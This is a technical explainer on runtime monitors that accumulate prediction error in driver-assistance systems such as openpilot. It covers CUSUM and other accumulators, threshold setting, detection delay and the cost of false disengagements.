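# Monitors that disengage driver assistance when prediction error accumulates

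## What the monitor compares and what happens when it aborts

Some driver-assistance systems run a monitor alongside the software that steers the car. The monitor compares what should be happening with what is happening. The size of the difference at one moment is called the mismatch, or residual. The monitor keeps a running total of the mismatch, called the accumulator. When the accumulator reaches a set value, called the threshold, the monitor raises an alarm and hands control back to the driver.

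Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) around a motorway bend with a radius of 500 metres. Its lane-centring software commands exactly that curve, but the car turns a tenth less than predicted, perhaps because the steering motor is weakening. Following the bend takes a sideways acceleration of v²/R = 1.8 m/s², so the car falls short by 0.18 m/s². A single reading of that size is weak evidence of a fault, because a gust of wind could also produce it. If the shortfall lasts and nothing corrects it, the car drifts outwards by ½ × 0.18 × t², or 9 centimetres after one second and 81 after three. A car 1.8 metres wide, centred in a 3.5-metre lane, has 85 centimetres to spare on each side. With these round numbers, the monitor has about three seconds to distinguish a lasting shortfall from a passing one, and the driver needs part of that time to react.

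The system is Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to supervise. SAE International, the engineering body that defines the levels, tells drivers that they "must constantly supervise these support features" (quoted in Radic, 2023, *Exploring Runtime Monitoring Techniques in the Automotive Domain for Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems*). The system works in a loop. A camera, sometimes with radar, records the road, and a neural network estimates where the lane lines and the vehicle ahead are. A controller turns those estimates into steering, throttle and brake commands, the car moves, and the sensors record the result. In openpilot, an open-source Level 2 system from the company comma.ai that owners add to their own cars, the loop runs about 100 times a second. A monitor can read data from several points in the loop, and the choice of point determines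 which faults it can detect.

### The pairs a monitor can compare

The monitor compares the motion that a model of the car predicts for each command with the motion that sensors measure. *Detecting Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles*, by Choi, Lee and colleagues, describes such a monitor for drones and ground rovers. As DroneBelow (2018) summarises the method, they fitted the coefficients of template motion equations to measured data, and the vehicle then used the equations to compute its expected state as it ran. The monitor raised an alarm if the discrepancy between expected and actual state accumulated past a threshold within a monitoring window.

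This comparison can expose a failing actuator, a slippery road or a poor model of the car, but it can also produce a large mismatch when no part has failed. Tesla's *Autopilot Features*, a chapter of the Model X manual, warns that Autosteer has limited steering, so the car may not manage tight turns. In such a turn, the car falls short of the curve because of a design limit.

Another feature of the same car can have a similar effect. In *Runtime Monitoring for Safety of Intelligent Vehicles*, Watanabe, Kang and colleagues (2018) simulated two features together. One holds the brakes when the car is about to be hit from behind. The other cuts engine torque when the driver stamps on the accelerator, which is presumed to be a mistake. The brake feature was designed on the assumption that the driver could still escape by pressing the accelerator. Each feature worked as intended, but the torque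 cut made that assumption false, and the monitor detected the violation.

A monitor that compares commanded with achieved motion cannot detect errors that arise before the command. In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025), Chen, Xiao and colleagues ran openpilot in a driving simulator and falsified its estimates of the road to imitate the effect of printed patterns that fool its neural network. In some runs, the car came within about two metres of the vehicle ahead, openpilot stopped detecting that vehicle, and the car accelerated into it. The car moved as commanded, so the monitor would have accumulated no error.

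To detect that kind of error, a monitor can compare the controller's output with that of an independent model. Chen and colleagues trained a small neural network on fault-free driving to predict the next throttle and steering values. Its inputs are the car's speed, the distance to the vehicle ahead, the positions of the lane lines, and the throttle and steering values over the last 20 control cycles (0.2 seconds). The monitor accumulates the difference between this prediction and openpilot's own command. If the model and controller have separate inputs, a corrupted input or a software error in one makes the two outputs disagree. A weak steering motor does not, because the monitor compares commands without measuring what the car did. The outputs can also disagree harmlessly, just as two competent drivers may brake at different moments for the same queue.

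A monitor can also compare the predicted movement of other road users with their observed movement. If the system predicts that the vehicle ahead will be 40 metres away in one second but then measures 34, either that vehicle braked unexpectedly or the tracking is wrong. Both are reasons for caution, but the mismatch alone doesn't show which occurred. The comparison is poor at detecting constant errors. Chen and colleagues shifted the reported distance by 10 metres once the true gap fell below 80 metres, by 15 metres below 25, and by 38 metres below 20. Between those steps, the shift is constant and the apparent closing speed is correct, so each prediction made from the false track agrees with the next false observation. This kind of monitor would register three isolated jumps and otherwise near-perfect agreement, while the car greatly overestimated the gap.

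The simplest check compares the car's expected engagement state with its reported one, to see whether each part of the system registers assistance as on. openpilot sends its commands through a separate safety device called the panda. *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, a post on comma.ai's blog, explains that the panda holds a variable for whether control messages may pass, which is set when the driver switches on cruise control and cleared when the driver cancels it or presses the brake. If openpilot's state is engaged while the panda's is not, the panda blocks the commands and openpilot no longer controls the car. Comparing the two states reveals missed messages and software that misreads a particular car model. It does not measure steering quality, so the mismatch is zero even when the car is drifting out of its lane, as long as every component registers assistance as on.

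### Faults that corrupt both sides

All four comparisons miss a fault that shifts both sides by the same amount, because the monitor measures only the difference between them. Engineers call this a common-cause fault. If one camera feeds both the controller and the model that checks it, a misread lane line shifts both outputs the same way.

Chen and colleagues measured how much this can matter in automatic emergency braking. Unlike an accumulating monitor, emergency braking acts on time to collision (the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the closing speed), but it depends on its inputs in the same way. When a fault falsified the distance to the vehicle ahead and the braking function used that false distance, it prevented 19.17% of accidents. With an independent, intact source of distance, the same braking rules prevented all of them. When the fault instead falsified the desired curvature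 of the path, the two sources gave nearly the same result, with 40.00% and 40.83% of accidents prevented. This is probably because the braking rules do not use curvature, so the fault did not corrupt their inputs. The benefit of an independent source therefore depends on whether the driver assistance and the braking function would otherwise share the falsified quantity.

This problem did not arise with their accumulating monitor because they assumed that its neural network had fault-free data from an independent or redundant sensor. The results therefore apply only to cars with such a sensor, not to cars whose monitor and controller share one camera.

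It also matters whether the errors are random. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), a paper on radio networks rather than cars, reports that existing guarantees for monitors that switch between controllers depend on the monitor's measurement error being either zero or random. Random error makes such a monitor wrong at some rate, which a designer can estimate and allow for. Deliberate corruption of the measurements breaks the guarantee abruptly. A frozen sensor or a misleading pattern on the back of a lorry seems closer to deliberate corruption than to random error, even when nobody intends harm.

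### Why monitors add mismatch up, and what waiting costs

Disengaging on single readings would make assistance unusable. At 100 readings a second, a monitor takes 360,000 an hour. If the mismatch in fault-free driving is random, independent from one reading to the next, and normally distributed, a limit at three standard deviations produces about 970 false alarms an hour. Requiring three readings in a row beyond the same limit reduces that to roughly one every 140 hours and delays detection by a few hundredths of a second.

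On real roads, a pothole or a gust disturbs many successive readings, and a sensor glitch can persist for several cycles, so the monitor needs a memory longer than three readings. It also has to account for the size of each mismatch, because one just over the limit is weaker evidence than a huge one. The monitoring tool that Watanabe and colleagues used can compute how far a signal is from violating a requirement, which helps to separate marginal cases from clear ones when signals are noisy, although their case study did not depend on this feature. A common accumulator, the cumulative sum (CUSUM), reflects both duration and size by adding each mismatch to a running total and subtracting a fixed allowance for ordinary error.

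Driverless-car research also uses persistence rules. The monitor in *AutoAgent0* (2026) tracks the driving model's uncertainty about its best options rather than prediction error. It intervenes only after three consecutive high-risk updates and releases control after five low-risk ones.

Every such rule adds detection delay, the time from the start of a real fault to the alarm. The acceptable delay depends on the fault. The slow drift in the bend left about three seconds. Active steering in the wrong direction leaves far less. According to comma.ai's documentation page *Safety*, openpilot's steering limits follow international standards and correspond to a sideways deviation of one metre after 0.9 seconds of maximum actuation. If the sideways acceleration were constant, the deviation would grow with the square of time, reaching a quarter of a metre after 0.45 seconds and four metres, more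 than a lane's width, after 1.8 seconds.

The driver's reaction time adds to the detection delay. Chen and colleagues assume an average of 2.5 seconds, and a driver that slow would miss the first metre even if the alarm sounded at once. They also varied the reaction time in simulations where only the driver could intervene. For faults in the desired curvature, drivers who reacted in one second prevented 77.5% of accidents, and drivers who took 3.5 seconds prevented 40%. These percentages are rough because the simulated drivers follow fixed rules. But for a driver relying on the alarm, a second of detection delay is about as harmful as a second of slow reaction.

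A designer can therefore make a monitor too slow or too sensitive. Late detection means that the alarm comes after the time for a safe correction has passed. In the extreme case, a fault never triggers an alarm. A false alarm is a threshold crossing when nothing is wrong, and if the system disengages because of it, the result is a false abort. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) states that a good monitor should raise safety without lowering availability, and intervene only when necessary.

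An alarm can be correct even when every component is working. Watanabe and colleagues distinguish a component that violates its specification from a situation that violates the assumptions behind the specification. Their example is a function that must work "if it is not snowing", so an alarm in snow is correct. An alarm in a bend too tight for the steering limits is also correct, since the driver has to act. Anyone counting false alarms has to decide first how to classify such cases, because the choice can change the count considerably.

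### What the system does after an alarm

The mildest response is a warning, which alerts the driver while assistance continues. In a soft disengagement, the system warns the driver and then stops assisting after a short interval unless the cause clears. In an immediate disengagement, it alerts the driver and stops assisting at once. openpilot uses both forms of disengagement, depending on the fault. All of these responses rely on a takeover, in which the driver resumes manual control.

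The remaining option is to switch to a backup controller. In Chen and colleagues' design, the independent model takes over throttle and steering when the accumulator passes the threshold, and keeps control until its output and openpilot's again agree to within the allowance. The result depends on how well the backup drives. Theirs prevented nearly all the forward collisions that false distances had caused, but it kept the lane badly and caused new accidents to the side. A driverless car needs some backup regardless, because it has no driver to take over. *AutoAgent0* first slows the car at 2.5 m/s² along the planned path, then brings it to a stop if the request persists for ten updates or the speed falls below 0.3 m/s.

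Level 2 systems mostly hand over to the driver, and comma.ai defends this in *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* by saying that in a Level 2 system "doing nothing is always a safe option". The engineering idea is sound, because if safety never depends on the system acting, it does not depend on the neural network being right, and owners can modify most of the software without touching the safety code. But the first principle in the same post is that the driver must always be paying attention, and doing nothing is safe only when the driver is. In *Safety*, comma.ai calls driver alertness "necessary, but not sufficient".

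If the driver is looking elsewhere on the bend, an abort turns a small fault into a large one. With the fault alone, the car turned a tenth too little and had about three seconds before it reached the line. If the monitor disengages the assistance and the wheels return to straight ahead, the car loses the whole 1.8 m/s² of lateral acceleration and drifts the same 85 centimetres in about one second. A real steering system would take a moment to straighten, so the true time is somewhat longer. A false abort causes the same drift in a car that had no fault.

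Regulators try to keep drivers ready for this. ERTICO's *New UN regulation paves the way* reports that the original United Nations rules for driver control assistance systems, the UN's name for this class of system, require hands on the wheel and monitoring of the driver's gaze, with alarms after 5 seconds, which is a long time in that bend. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) reports that in January 2026 a UN working party endorsed new rules that also permit hands-off driving on motorways. In *Lateral Controllability for Automated Driving*, a closed-track experiment with 61 participants at speeds up to 110 km/h, whether drivers had their hands on the wheel significantly affected how well they recovered from unexpected wrong steering torque.

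The best response therefore depends on what the faulty system is still doing. If it supplies nine tenths of the steering a bend requires, keeping it on for a few seconds while the driver looks up is safer than switching it off. If it is steering towards the next lane, waiting those few seconds is too dangerous, and assistance should stop at once. An accumulator that records only the size of the error cannot distinguish these cases, so the monitor also needs the error's direction.

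## How mismatch is accumulated: counters, averages and cumulative sums

The common rules for accumulating mismatch differ in how long an old reading affects the result and in whether a large mismatch counts more than a small one. To compare them, this section uses a hypothetical monitor that updates 100 times a second. The mismatch at step t, written mₜ, is zero until a fault begins and 0.06 in arbitrary units afterward.

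### Counters

The simplest rule counts consecutive readings above a limit c:

nₜ = nₜ₋₁ + 1 if mₜ > c, otherwise nₜ = 0; alarm when nₜ reaches N.

With c = 0.04 and N = 100, the fault raises an alarm after 100 steps, or one second. But a single reading below the limit resets the count to zero. If the fault vanishes for one step in every fifty, perhaps because a worn connector briefly makes contact, the count never gets past 49 and the alarm never sounds, although the fault is present 98% of the time. *Change Detection Algorithms*, a chapter of a textbook by Basseville and Nikiforov, describes a more tolerant version called a run test, which raises the alarm when a set number of crossings occur among several successive samples, even if the crossings are not consecutive.

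An up-down counter, or leaky counter, has a similar effect without storing past readings:

nₜ = nₜ₋₁ + u if mₜ > c, otherwise nₜ = max(0, nₜ₋₁ − d).

With u = d = 1 and an alarm at 100, the intermittent fault raises the count by 48 every 50 steps and triggers the alarm at step 104. The count climbs in the long run only if readings exceed the limit more than d/(u + d) of the time, so a counter with equal steps will normally miss a fault that shows in fewer than half the readings. Setting u to 3 lowers that fraction to a quarter, but noise then also raises the count faster.

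Both counters record only whether each reading exceeds a threshold, so a fault with a mismatch of 0.5 takes as long to raise the alarm as one with 0.06, and a lasting mismatch of 0.039 is never counted.

### Windows and averages

A sliding-window sum uses the size of each reading. It covers a fixed number of recent readings, here 100, and a computer updates it by adding the newest and subtracting the one that drops out:

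Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ + mₜ − mₜ₋₁₀₀; alarm when Wₜ exceeds a set total.

The monitor adds up the mismatch readings from the last second, all weighted equally. If the alarm threshold is 4, the fault raises the alarm after 67 steps, and a mismatch of 0.5 raises it after nine. A steady mismatch of 0.03 never sums to more than 3, so it never raises the alarm.

Some monitors test separate blocks of readings instead of a sliding window. In the Shewhart control chart of 1931, for example, an inspector takes N samples, tests their average and starts again. Blocks need less memory, but if a short fault straddles two blocks, its evidence is split between two tests.

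An exponentially weighted moving average lets old readings fade gradually:

Aₜ = (1 − α)Aₜ₋₁ + αmₜ; alarm when Aₜ exceeds a set level.

The weight of each reading shrinks by the factor 1 − α at every step, so α = 0.01 gives a memory of roughly 100 steps that fades gradually. With an alarm level of 0.04, the fault raises the alarm after 110 steps. The average settles towards the size of the mismatch, so a steady mismatch of 0.03 never raises the alarm. Windows and averages share this limitation, because a fault that lasts longer than their memory adds no further evidence.

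### The cumulative sum

The CUSUM has no fixed memory length. Its total gains each mismatch minus the allowance b and never falls below zero:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + mₜ − b); alarm when Sₜ exceeds the threshold h.

With b = 0.02 and h = 4, the fault adds 0.04 per step, so the total is exactly 4 after 100 steps and passes the threshold on step 101, about one second after the fault began. The intermittent fault adds 0.04 on 49 of every 50 steps and subtracts 0.02 on the other, which delays the alarm only to step 104. A single spike of 1.0 adds 0.98, about a quarter of the threshold, and the total then falls back to zero in half a second. A steady mismatch of 0.03 adds only 0.01 per step, but none of it expires, so the alarm comes after about four seconds.

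| Rule and settings | Steady 0.06 | 0.06, absent one step in fifty | Steady 0.5 | Steady 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consecutive counter, limit 0.04, alarm at 100 | 100 steps | never | 100 steps | never |
| Up-down counter, limit 0.04, alarm at 100 | 100 | 104 | 100 | never |
| Sum over 100 steps, alarm above 4 | 67 | 68 | 9 | never |
| Weighted average, α = 0.01, alarm above 0.04 | 110 | 114 | 9 | never |
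| CUSUM, b = 0.02, alarm above 4 | 101 | 104 | 9 | 401 |

The table doesn't rank the rules by speed, because its settings are round numbers that, with real noise, would produce a different number of false alarms in each row. A fair comparison would first tune every rule to the same false-alarm rate.

The total drained within half a second of the spike only because the mismatch afterwards was zero. If ordinary driving produced a constant mismatch of 0.02, the total would never drain, and the fifth spike of this size would raise a false alarm even if the spikes were minutes apart. Ghafouri and Koutsoukos (2016), in *Resilient Supervisory Control of Autonomous Intersections in the Presence of Sensor Attacks*, deal with this by choosing b so that mismatch minus b averages below zero in normal operation. Their monitor covers automated vehicles at an intersection, and an alarm switches them to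 manual driving or a fail-safe controller.

*Attack-Aware Multi-Sensor Integration Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation Systems* (Lee, Cho and Min, 2017) gives a rule for driverless navigation that adds the absolute residual at every step and subtracts no allowance. The total can only rise until it is reset, so ordinary noise eventually pushes it past any fixed threshold and causes a false alarm. With an ordinary mismatch of 0.01 and a threshold of 4, this would happen about every four seconds. In the paper's simulation, the satellite position jumped by 10 metres after 40 seconds, and the total crossed its limit at the right moment. But a short run with one large fault is a weak test for false alarms caused by slowly accumulating noise.

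### Persistent error below the allowance

The CUSUM also misses any steady mismatch no larger than its allowance. With an allowance of 0.02, a steady mismatch of 0.02 adds 0.02 and loses 0.02 at every step, so the total stays at zero for the whole drive. In the motorway bend described earlier, the shortfall in sideways acceleration was 0.18 m/s². If the designer had set the allowance at 0.2 m/s² to tolerate gusts and sloping road surfaces, the total would still be zero when the car reached the lane line about three seconds later.

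Ghafouri and Koutsoukos calculated how much error such a monitor can miss. An error goes undetected at a given step if the mismatch is at most h + b − S, where S is the total from the previous step. Starting from a total of zero, the invented monitor would miss one jump of 4.02, then a mismatch of 0.02 at every step after that.

These small errors can add up to a large one because their monitor predicts each position from the previous measured position, which may itself be false. If the unit were metres, an undetected error of 0.02 per step, at 100 steps a second, would move the reported position away from the true one at two metres per second. They were considering a deliberate attacker, but a slowly drifting sensor could cause the same error.

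A second accumulator with a smaller allowance and a higher threshold can detect weaker faults, though more slowly. Its allowance must still exceed the average mismatch in normal operation so that the total can fall back toward zero, so it will still miss faults that keep the average mismatch below that allowance.

### From Wald's test to Page's rule

The allowance may look like a practical fix, but it can be derived from a statistical test. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald devised the sequential probability ratio test, which examines readings one at a time and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Let p₀ be the probability density of the mismatch in normal running and p₁ its density under a fault. Each reading contributes the log-likelihood ratio

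sₜ = ln(p₁(mₜ)/p₀(mₜ)),

which is positive when the reading is more probable under the fault. The test adds these contributions up from zero. If the total reaches an upper limit h, the test decides that there is a fault, and if it falls to a lower limit, the test decides that running is normal.

A monitor cannot stop once it has decided that running is normal, because a fault may begin a second later. In 1954 E. S. Page proposed restarting the test after each such decision and stopping only when it decides that there is a fault. He suggested on intuition that the lower limit should be zero, and *Change Detection Algorithms* lists the later proofs that he was right. Any total at or below zero then restarts from zero, and the repeated test reduces to one line:

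gₜ = max(0, gₜ₋₁ + sₜ); alarm when gₜ reaches h.

The average of s is negative in normal running and positive under the fault, so the total tends to stay low until the fault begins and then climbs. The total equals the largest sum of log-likelihood ratios over all possible starting times, or zero if all of those sums are negative. The monitor can therefore test every possible start of the fault while storing only one number. The first step after the total was last zero is the maximum-likelihood estimate of when the fault began, which helps anyone reading the logs after a disengagement.

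Suppose the readings are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the fault moves their mean from μ₀ to μ₁. Then

s = ((μ₁ − μ₀)/σ²) × (m − (μ₀ + μ₁)/2).

The factor in front only rescales the threshold. The remaining term is the mismatch minus an allowance b, set halfway between the two means, so b = 0.02 suits a fault that raises the mean from 0 to 0.04.

A mismatch recorded as a size cannot be negative, so a normal distribution around zero fits it badly. An exponential distribution also leads to plain subtraction, but with a different allowance. If its mean rises from 0.01 to 0.04, the correct allowance is ln 4/(1/0.01 − 1/0.04), or about 0.018, while the midpoint is 0.025. For many other distributions, s is not linear in the mismatch, so subtracting a constant is only an approximation.

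### What Lorden and Moustakides proved

Page's rule has a strong claim to being the best possible, under specific conditions. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, posed the problem as a trade-off. Fix a minimum mean time to false alarm, γ. Among all rules that meet it, find the one with the smallest mean detection delay in the worst case, where the worst case covers both the moment the fault begins and the readings that came before it. If T is the step of the alarm and j the step of the first faulty reading, the quantity to minimise is

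D(T) = supⱼ ess sup Eⱼ[(T − j + 1)⁺ | m₁, …, mⱼ₋₁].

Here E is an average, the superscript plus replaces negative values with zero, and "ess sup" is the largest value over earlier readings, ignoring those with zero probability. For a CUSUM, the worst earlier readings are those that leave the total at zero when the fault begins.

Lorden proved that, for large γ, no rule that meets the false-alarm limit can bring this delay below roughly ln γ/K, where K is the average log-likelihood ratio of a faulty reading, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A CUSUM of log-likelihood ratios with its threshold at ln γ meets the false-alarm limit, and the ratio of its delay to this bound tends to one as γ grows.

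Because of the logarithm, false alarms can in theory be made much rarer with only a small increase in detection delay. If the errors are normal and the fault shifts their mean by half a standard deviation, K is 0.125, and making false alarms ten times rarer delays detection by about 18 steps.

Moustakides (1986) proved in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions* that the result holds exactly for any mean time to false alarm γ, not only in the limit of large γ. A CUSUM with its threshold set to give γ has the smallest worst-case mean delay of any rule whose mean time to false alarm is at least γ.

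Both proofs assume that the readings are independent, that they follow one distribution before the fault and another from then on, and that the designer knows both distributions. *Optimality of Non-Restarting CUSUM charts* (Lau and Gandy, 2012) also states two technical conditions, one of which is that the same readings are possible under both distributions.

The result also depends on how delay is measured. *A Note on Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution* (Yakir, 1997) recounts that Pollak found a version of a different rule, the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, to be asymptotically optimal in a related formulation. And because D(T) is a mean, the theorem sets no upper limit on the delay in any single fault, which matters if the driver has only three seconds to react.

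### Which assumptions fail on the road

A designer rarely knows how large a mismatch a fault will produce, and the CUSUM is optimal only for the fault size used to set its allowance. *Change Detection Algorithms* gives three ways to choose that size: the smallest fault of interest, the most likely one, or the one that would do the most harm if missed. For a steering monitor, a sensible choice is the smallest fault that would take the car out of its lane before the driver could respond. The chapter also describes a test that estimates the fault's size from the readings, but its general form has to re-examine the fault's possible starting times at every step, so it needs to store more than one number.

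Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, deal with the same uncertainty in driverless cars that predict the paths of other road users. If they know only the mean and variance of the errors in unfamiliar conditions, they use a normal distribution with those values. If they know nothing about those errors, they shift the distribution of ordinary errors upwards by the smallest change worth detecting.

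The fault-free error distribution also varies. Guo and Su fitted the errors of two prediction models on three public driving datasets and found a low-error mode and a high-error mode each time. The high-error share ranged from 5.9% for one model on motorway recordings to 42.3% for the other on recordings from city junctions. The number of road users and their speeds were poor indicators of when the mode had switched. A fixed allowance would therefore either cause false alarms in town or hide faults on the motorway, depending on where it was set.

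One solution is to infer the current mode from the latest error and adapt the threshold to that mode. However, a fault can look like a difficult scene, so a monitor that tolerates more error in difficult scenes may also tolerate the fault.

At 100 readings a second, errors are far from independent, because a gust or a misread lane line affects many readings in a row. If each error carries over nine tenths of the previous one, the sum of the errors over a long stretch typically drifts about 4.4 times as far as the sum of independent errors of the same size. A threshold calculated for independent errors would then be much too low.

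*TWIN* (2025), a study of methods for detecting changes in a data stream, found in simulations that one family of detectors raised more false alarms than its nominal level allowed, particularly when the noise was correlated.

According to *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025), a review of the statistician T. L. Lai's work, the CUSUM remains asymptotically optimal for dependent data under certain regularity conditions. To use that result, a designer has to calculate the likelihood of each reading given the earlier ones, so that the total records only what the earlier readings did not predict. This requires a good model of how errors persist, both in normal driving and during the fault.

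Lorden's criterion may also be wrong for a car, because it counts an alarm half a second before a fault as a false alarm, just like one an hour too soon. *Quickest Change Detection Using Mismatched CUSUM* (2024) uses a vehicle example to argue that a driver would welcome a slightly early alarm. It replaces the probability of a false alarm with the average time by which alarms come too early.

On the road, the detector relies on a weaker condition, that the average step is below zero in normal driving and above zero under the fault. The total then usually stays low until the fault begins and rises afterwards. The delay in detecting a lasting fault is roughly the threshold divided by the average gain per step, or 4/0.04 = 100 steps in the example. The weaker condition is enough for a working detector, although another rule could be faster at the same false-alarm rate. *Generalized Stochastic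 Approximation of the Log-Likelihood Ratio for Robust Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2026) likewise does not claim that the alarm based on its substitute for the likelihood ratio is optimal.

### Direction and scale

To tell weak steering from steering towards the next lane, a monitor has to keep the sign of the error. Page's two-sided version uses the signed error r and runs two totals:

S⁺ₜ = max(0, S⁺ₜ₋₁ + rₜ − b) and S⁻ₜ = max(0, S⁻ₜ₋₁ − rₜ − b).

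The monitor raises an alarm when either total passes the threshold, and which total passed it indicates the direction of the error. The system can then compare that direction with the bend to choose between an immediate and a soft disengagement.

Signed errors also make a small bias easier to detect. Suppose the noise is normal with standard deviation σ, and a fault shifts its mean from zero to 0.5σ. The average signed error rises by the full 0.5σ, but the average absolute error rises only from about 0.80σ to 0.90σ, because noise already makes most readings fairly large.

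The drawback of signed totals is that errors in opposite directions cancel. If the car weaves, with an error of 0.06 to the right for half a second and then to the left for half a second, each signed total rises to 2 and falls back to zero. An absolute total would raise the alarm after 101 steps. A monitor meant to detect both steady bias and weaving needs both signed and absolute totals.

Ordinary error also varies with speed. If the system misjudges the curvature of the 500-metre bend by 1%, the error in sideways acceleration is 0.018 m/s² at 30 metres per second and a quarter of that at 15. Dividing each mismatch by its expected spread at that speed allows the monitor to use the same allowance at both speeds.

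Kang and Seo (2026), in *CUSP*, apply this kind of scaling to an off-road robot. The quantity they accumulate is a neural network's estimate of approaching danger, not a prediction error, but the arithmetic works for either. They subtract the median score of normal driving and divide by 1.4826 times the median absolute deviation, which matches the standard deviation for normally distributed data and is less sensitive to extreme values. The scaled score z then enters an ordinary CUSUM:

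Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k), with k = 3.

A score adds to the total only if it is more than three units of spread above the median. Like the designers of other practical monitors, Kang and Seo do not treat their score as a likelihood ratio or claim that their method is optimal.

Some monitors measure the median and spread of the mismatch on a short warm-up drive at each site, then keep both values fixed. If a monitor updated the spread continually, a growing fault would increase the spread and so reduce the scaled mismatch. Fixed values avoid this, but a fault already present during the warm-up would be included in the baseline.

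### Driver steering, resets and latched alarms

When the driver pulls the wheel against the steering motor, the car leaves the commanded path and the mismatch is large even though nothing is broken. A monitor that compares commanded and achieved motion therefore has to stop accumulating mismatch while the driver steers, and the designer has to decide what to do with the existing total during that time.

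Holding the total preserves the evidence from before the driver acted, but an old total of 3.9 leaves almost no margin when assistance resumes. Clearing the total restores the margin but can also hide repeated failures. If the driver corrects a failing system once a second, each correction clears the total just before the 101 steps needed for an alarm are complete, so the alarm never triggers. Letting the total drain at its normal rate of 0.02 per step is a compromise, because a short correction then erases little of it.

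Human corrections are evidence of a fault. Kang and Seo assume that a person who takes over the robot judged its path unsafe some time before, and they train their alarm on that earlier judgement. They exclude stretches under human control from the data that define normal driving.

Monitors usually reset the total to zero after an alarm. Lau and Gandy explain that this practice came from industry, where a reset coincided with the repair of a machine. Disengaging the assistance doesn't repair the fault, which may still be there when the driver switches the assistance back on. A monitor that starts from zero then needs another 101 steps to detect it. Some practitioners restart the total at half the threshold instead, which cuts the wait to 51 steps but makes a false alarm more likely just after assistance resumes.

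A latched alarm stays on until a separate event clears it, such as the driver switching the assistance on again. This suits an immediate disengagement, because steering that came back by itself could surprise the driver. In a soft disengagement, the warning should end if the cause clears, so the accumulator has to keep running after the alarm. It then needs an upper limit. Without one, a mismatch of 0.5 lasting ten seconds would raise the total to 480. Even with no further mismatch, the total would take almost four minutes to fall back to 4, compared with two seconds if it were capped at 8.

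Lau and Gandy proved an optimality result for capped totals of this kind when independent readings switch repeatedly between two known distributions. Their scheme can also use hysteresis, where the alarm starts at one level and clears at a lower one. Without hysteresis, a total hovering around 4 could switch a warning on and off many times a second. The counters in the driverless system *AutoAgent0* work similarly, requiring more updates to release control than to intervene.

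In 10,000 simulated runs, Lau and Gandy kept the alarm level at 5 and compared clearing levels of 5, 3 and 1. Between the two levels, the monitor signalled neither a fault nor normal running. A wider gap produced fewer false signals but also fewer correct ones. In a car, a warning that clears too early can leave the driver relying on steering that is still faulty, which is worse than the nuisance of a warning that stays on a second too long. This is a reason to set the clearing level low.

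## How the threshold is chosen

The threshold must be high enough to keep the number of false aborts per hour tolerable to drivers. A higher threshold also delays detection, so it must be low enough for the monitor to detect a fault before the fault causes harm. If no threshold meets both limits, the designer has to change something else.

### From false aborts per hour to a threshold

Suppose the threshold allows one false abort per 1,000 hours of assisted driving. A driver who uses assistance for 300 hours a year would experience one about every three years, and there would be about 30,000 a year across a manufacturer's fleet of 100,000 such cars.

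The statistician David Siegmund published a formula in 1985 that converts such a budget into a threshold. Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay (2024), in *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of CUSUM Chart*, use it for factory inspection because it is simple. It applies to a CUSUM that watches for a shift in one direction, with independent and normally distributed errors. Measure everything, including the allowance b and the threshold h, in standard deviations of the ordinary error, and let δ be the shift that a fault causes. The average number of readings before an alarm is then approximately

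L = (exp(−2Δh′) + 2Δh′ − 1)/(2Δ²), where Δ = δ − b and h′ = h + 1.166.

The added 1.166 corrects for the fact that the total moves in steps and usually jumps past the threshold instead of landing on it.

With an allowance of 0.5, fault-free driving (δ = 0) gives L = 2(exp(h′) − h′ − 1). A fault that shifts the error by one standard deviation (δ = 1) gives L = 2(exp(−h′) + h′ − 1). A threshold of 5 therefore produces a false alarm every 938 readings on average and detects the fault after about 10. At 100 readings a second, that is a false alarm every 9 seconds and a delay of 0.10 seconds. Raising the threshold to 17.8 increases the time between false alarms to about 1,000 hours, while the delay rises only to 0.36 seconds.

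Each unit added to the threshold reduces the chance that a climb reaches it in fault-free driving by the same factor, but delays the detection of a fault by only a fixed amount of time. Adding 2.3 to the threshold makes false alarms ten times rarer and delays detection by about five readings. This is the logarithmic trade-off that Lorden's bound implied, and *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) derives it for CUSUMs of log-likelihood ratios in general.

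A monitor that keeps two running totals, one for each direction of error, can raise a false alarm from either. The two false alarm rates add, so the time between false alarms halves, and raising both thresholds by about 0.7 restores it. Rates also add across separate monitors, so a car that runs ten of them has to keep their combined false alarm rate within a single limit.

*Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009) describes Siegmund's approximations as fairly accurate for small shifts in normally distributed data. The approximation is therefore a minor source of error, and the assumptions of independence and normality matter far more.

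### What correlation and heavy tails do to the budget

A gust of wind affects many readings in a row, so their errors are correlated, and a threshold calculated for independent errors is too low. *EWMA and CUSUM Control Charts in the Presence of Correlation* (1997) reports that such correlation can significantly affect CUSUM charts.

To estimate the effect, a designer can replace the variance in Siegmund's formula with the sum of the covariances at all time lags. *Monitoring autocorrelated processes using a distribution-free tabular CUSUM chart* estimates that sum from training data. In the earlier example, where each error carries over nine tenths of the previous one, the sum is 19 times the ordinary variance. The 100 readings in one second of driving then provide about as much information about a lasting shift as five independent readings. With the threshold of 17.8, false alarms would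 come seconds apart instead of 1,000 hours apart.

Raising the threshold brings false alarms back within the budget, but with a much longer detection delay. The table gives the mean delay for a fault of one standard deviation, with each threshold set to meet the stated false-alarm budget.

| Mean time to false alarm | Threshold, independent errors | Delay, independent errors | Delay, nine tenths carried over |
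|---|---|---|---|
| 9 seconds | 5 | 0.10 s | 0.9 s |
| 1 hour | 10.9 | 0.22 s | 3.1 s |
| 100 hours | 15.5 | 0.31 s | 4.8 s |
| 1,000 hours | 17.8 | 0.36 s | 5.7 s |
| 10,000 hours | 20.1 | 0.41 s | 6.6 s |

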